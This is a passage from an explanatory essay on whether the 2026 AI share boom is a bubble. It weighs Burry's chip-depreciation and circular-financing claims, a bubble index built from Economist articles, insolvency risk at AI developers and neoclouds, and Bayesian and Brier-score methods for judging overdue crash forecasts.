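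The evidence so far is against Burry on the chips. Silicon Data, which publishes daily rental prices for AI chips, has found that older chips are keeping their value better than expected. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, said rents for some were rising. Nvidia said in August that cloud companies were using all of its chips and that supply would stay short until at least the end of its 2028 financial year. It was still selling chips two generations old. If a chip earns as much rent in its fourth year as in its second, writing it off in three years would understate its value.

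But rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what rents will be in 2029. Duprey points out that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could end the shortage and reduce demand for older ones. Nvidia also had an incentive to describe demand as strong. Burry's forecast gives an amount and runs to the end of 2028, so neither side can settle the question yet. If older chips are still earning good rents by that date, he will have been wrong.

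His other argument is that the AI boom repeats the financial tricks from before 2008. In August 2026 he wrote that much of Nvidia's future revenue depended on circular financing, in which Nvidia funds the customers that buy its chips. He also pointed to off-balance-sheet vehicles and to insurers owned by the companies whose risks they cover. *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008* (Moadel, 2026) describes both as ways to take on risky debt that outsiders cannot easily see.

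Suppose, as an example of circular financing, that a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in a data-centre company, which spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to produce. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, but it has $3 billion less cash and owns shares in its customer. If the data-centre company finds enough paying users, those shares are worth something and the profit was real. If it fails, the chipmaker has lost $3 billion. Investors who mistook the sales for ordinary demand will have paid too much for the chipmaker's shares, but the deal itself leaves the chipmaker with no debt. The chipmaker would be in danger only if it had borrowed heavily to make many such investments.

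Burry wrote that "the shenanigans are apparent today for those that care to look". If so, the parallel with secretly insolvent firms is weaker, because lenders can look too. As a forecast of share prices, his warning did well within three months: Nvidia's shares fell 24%, from about $215 on the day of the warning to about $163 at the close on 13 November. He had to wait longer on his earlier wager, which he was already defending in November 2025, eleven months before Nvidia's shares peaked.

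### A bubble index made from old newspaper articles

Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge have tried to measure the risk of a bubble from the way journalists write. Their main estimate was a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. London Business School announced the study on 25 November 2026 in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), an article co-written by Marco Grotteria, one of the study's authors.

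The economists used AI language models to analyze about 796,000 articles that The Economist published between 1843 and 2013. About 468,000 of them discussed financial markets in some depth, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The models scored each of these for signs of speculation, and the economists combined the scores into an index. They compared it with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com boom and the housing boom. For the period before the dot-com crash, the method gave a probability of 94%.

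The 97% comes from only one of the study's three statistical models. The other two put the probability of a bubble at about 40%, which is less likely than not but still far above the historical average, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). The Intellectualist's *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (2026) also stresses the range. A headline that gives only the 97% makes a bubble seem more certain than the full results do.

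Journalists warn of crashes far more often than crashes happen, which the researchers call "crying wolf". On average the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but one followed only 5.7% of the time, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The researchers therefore look for periods when journalists sound more worried than usual. CFi.CN reports that the index detected the signal in 74% of bubble periods. Techkoll gives the same figure as a share of comparisons, which would be a different measure.

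Even if the index does catch 74% of bubbles, the reliability of an alarm depends on how often it also sounds when there is no bubble. Suppose markets are in a bubble 10% of the time. Then 100 of every 1,000 months are bubble months, and the alarm sounds in 74 of them.

| False alarms in the other 900 months | All alarms | Chance that an alarm means a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, or 180 months | 254 | 29% |
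| 5%, or 45 months | 119 | 62% |
| 0.25%, or about 2 months | 76 | 97% |

The 97% figure would be justified only if false alarms were as rare as one ordinary month in 400. An exceptionally high reading might be that rare, but nobody can measure such a small rate with much confidence from 22 bubbles. So small changes in the model can change the answer a lot, which may be why three models disagreed so much.

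The reading is for September, just before Nvidia's shares peaked, but the researchers published it seven weeks after the peak, which also limits what it proves. And a high chance that a sector is in a bubble is different from a high chance that it will crash soon. CFi.CN reports that the index made forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months 11% more accurate, which is useful but far from enough to predict the month of a crash.

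Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, said in January 2026 that AI was not yet a bubble, and Nvidia's shares peaked nine months later. By November, when much of the fall had already happened, he put the chance that AI was a bubble at 70%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*. He said that a lot had changed during the year, and that one sign was well-informed investors getting out of shares. That fits the older evidence, since heavy sales of new shares were among the features that Greenwood and colleagues found before crashes.

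### Which AI companies could run out of money

Someone who compares AI to 2008 needs to name companies that could fail, because a fall in share prices does not by itself stop a company from paying its bills. Lenders brought down Lehman and New Century within weeks, while MBIA's creditors had to wait for decades. AI companies also differ in how long their creditors must wait.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet could be badly overvalued without being close to insolvency. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua. If its customers halved their orders, its profits and share price would fall, but it would not need new lenders to stay open. Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits from older businesses, such as office software and search advertising, to cover their mistakes in AI. There is very little to support a forecast that one of these three is secretly bankrupt.

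Companies that develop AI models and spend more than they earn depend on new investment. Money from selling shares never falls due, so shareholders cannot start a run. Their power comes when the company needs more. Suppose a developer has $60 billion in cash, earns $40 billion a year and spends $70 billion. Its cash lasts

60 ÷ (70 − 40) = 2 years.

If the developer earns only $30 billion and spends the same, the cash lasts a year and a half. That is why investors reacted so strongly to the news that OpenAI was behind its targets. A developer in this position can cut its spending, which is mostly on computing, or raise more money at a lower price. It becomes insolvent only if it cannot do either in time, or if it has already signed contracts it cannot escape. Anthropic's share sale in November gave it new money with no repayment date, even though first-day buyers soon regretted the price.

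Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, falls between the safest companies and the most exposed. Moadel reports that Oracle planned to spend $70 billion on equipment and buildings in its 2027 financial year and to raise $40 billion of that through new debt and shares. To keep building at that pace, it needs lenders and investors to provide money every year, though it could slow down. It also reported $638 billion of contracted work that it has not yet delivered. It will earn that income only if its customers can pay, so a failure among AI developers could leave it unable to cover its debt from those contracts.

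Nebius and CoreWeave are neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI computers. They come closest to the lenders of 2008, because a loss of investor confidence can directly affect their debts. Nebius has raised money through convertible debt, share warrants that Nvidia paid for in advance, and leases on buildings that have not opened yet. Convertible debt lets lenders take shares instead of cash when the loan matures. If a company has borrowed $1 billion convertible at $150 a share, and its shares trade at $220 at maturity, the lenders take shares and the company repays nothing, but at $100 it has to find $1 billion in cash. Leases carry a similar risk, because rent begins when the building opens, even if no customers have come.

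Investors were already treating these groups differently in October 2026. In *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, Mathis (2026) quotes David Lebovitz of JPMorgan, who saw markets starting to distinguish between "players, business models and financing approaches". The Australian data-centre company Firmus had just retreated from a plan to sell shares to the public. New borrowing was also becoming more expensive. On 4 December the American government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates five days later.

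If neoclouds fail, it will probably be when their loans mature or their customers' contracts end. A neocloud with five-year loans and five-year customer contracts could survive a long slump, even if its chips were worth less than its debts. A forecaster who called it insolvent could be right for several years before anything happened. But the loans and contracts would have set the length of that delay from the start, so the forecaster could have named the date in advance.

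### What a quiet year should do to a forecast

The fund manager John Hussman warned in November 2026 against treating a bubble's length as proof that it does not exist. In Hussman Funds' *The Free Money Bubble* (2026), he argues that low interest rates, then pandemic deficits and finally AI spending have kept speculation going for more than a decade. He is right that a long boom does not disprove a bubble, but a year without a crash is still evidence against one. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, shows how strong that evidence is.

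Suppose a listener is undecided between two views of a sector. A forecaster says that it is about to burst, which the listener takes to mean a 50% chance of a crash each year. The other view is that it is an ordinary industry, with a chance of 7%. The odds on the forecaster's view are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a listener who is undecided starts with odds of 1. After a year without a crash,

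new odds = old odds × (1 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.07) = old odds × 0.54.

Odds of 0.54 are equal to a probability of 35%. The table repeats the calculation for longer waits, and for forecasters who claim less.

| Years without a crash | Forecaster claims 50% a year | Forecaster claims 31% a year | Forecaster claims 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 43% | 49% |
| 2 | 22% | 36% | 48% |
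| 3 | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| 4 | 8% | 23% | 47% |

Within three years without a crash, the listener should lose most of their trust in the bold forecaster. Their estimate of the chance of a crash in the next year should also fall, from 28.5% at the start to about 13%. A forecaster who claims only a 10% chance each year loses hardly any credibility, but has said little more than that crashes sometimes happen. Many forecasters whose predictions are overdue spoke as if the crash were months away, but defend themselves as if they had said only that it would come one day.

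If a crash comes in the third year, the odds move in the other direction. The listener multiplies them by 0.50 ÷ 0.07, or about 7, which raises the bold forecaster's 22% to 67%. Predicting the crash too early was a mistake, but a smaller one than seeing no danger.

Applying this to the fall in Nvidia's shares takes more care, because one company's shares drop by 40% far more often than a whole industry's do. Suppose that a share as volatile as Nvidia's would fall that far in one year out of four even if nothing were wrong with AI. Two quiet years would then lower the probability that the bold forecaster is right from 50% to 31%, and a fall in the third year would raise it to only 47%. On those assumptions, the fall in autumn 2026 restores most, but not all, of the credibility that such a forecaster had lost.

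A fixed deadline needs a similar correction. An 80% chance of a crash within five years is equal to about 27.5% a year. After two quiet years, three years remain, and the same yearly risk gives

1 − 0.725³ = 62%.

A forecaster who still gives 80% for the original deadline must have found new reasons to worry, and Remmelt gave such reasons when he explained his changes. If the 80% now covers the next five years instead, the forecaster has moved the deadline two years later without saying so.

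Another way to compare forecasters is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 for a crash, 0 for none). A lower score is better. Suppose two years pass without a crash and one comes in the third.

| Chance of a crash given each year | Year 1, no crash | Year 2, no crash | Year 3, crash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
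| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 31% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 7% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

The forecaster who gave a 90% chance of a crash every year was eventually right, but scored worse than someone who tossed a coin and worse than the person who thought a crash very unlikely. The forecaster who used the base rate for booms scored best. One crash is too few to rank forecasters, but the same calculation works for any number of forecasts that each gave a probability and a date.

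A claim that a particular company is secretly insolvent should often lose credibility faster than a claim that a sector is overvalued. Suppose a listener gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and a solvent company has a 97% chance of surviving any given year. If the company relies on short-term loans, as Lehman did, it might have only a 10% chance of surviving the year if insolvent. If it does survive, the listener's estimate should fall from 50% to about 9%. If the company instead resembles MBIA and has no large payments due for decades, it might have a 90% chance of surviving the year even if insolvent, so its survival should lower the estimate only to 48%. For a developer with two years of cash, survival during those two years is almost no evidence about whether the claim is true, and the price that new investors pay when the cash runs low is much stronger evidence.
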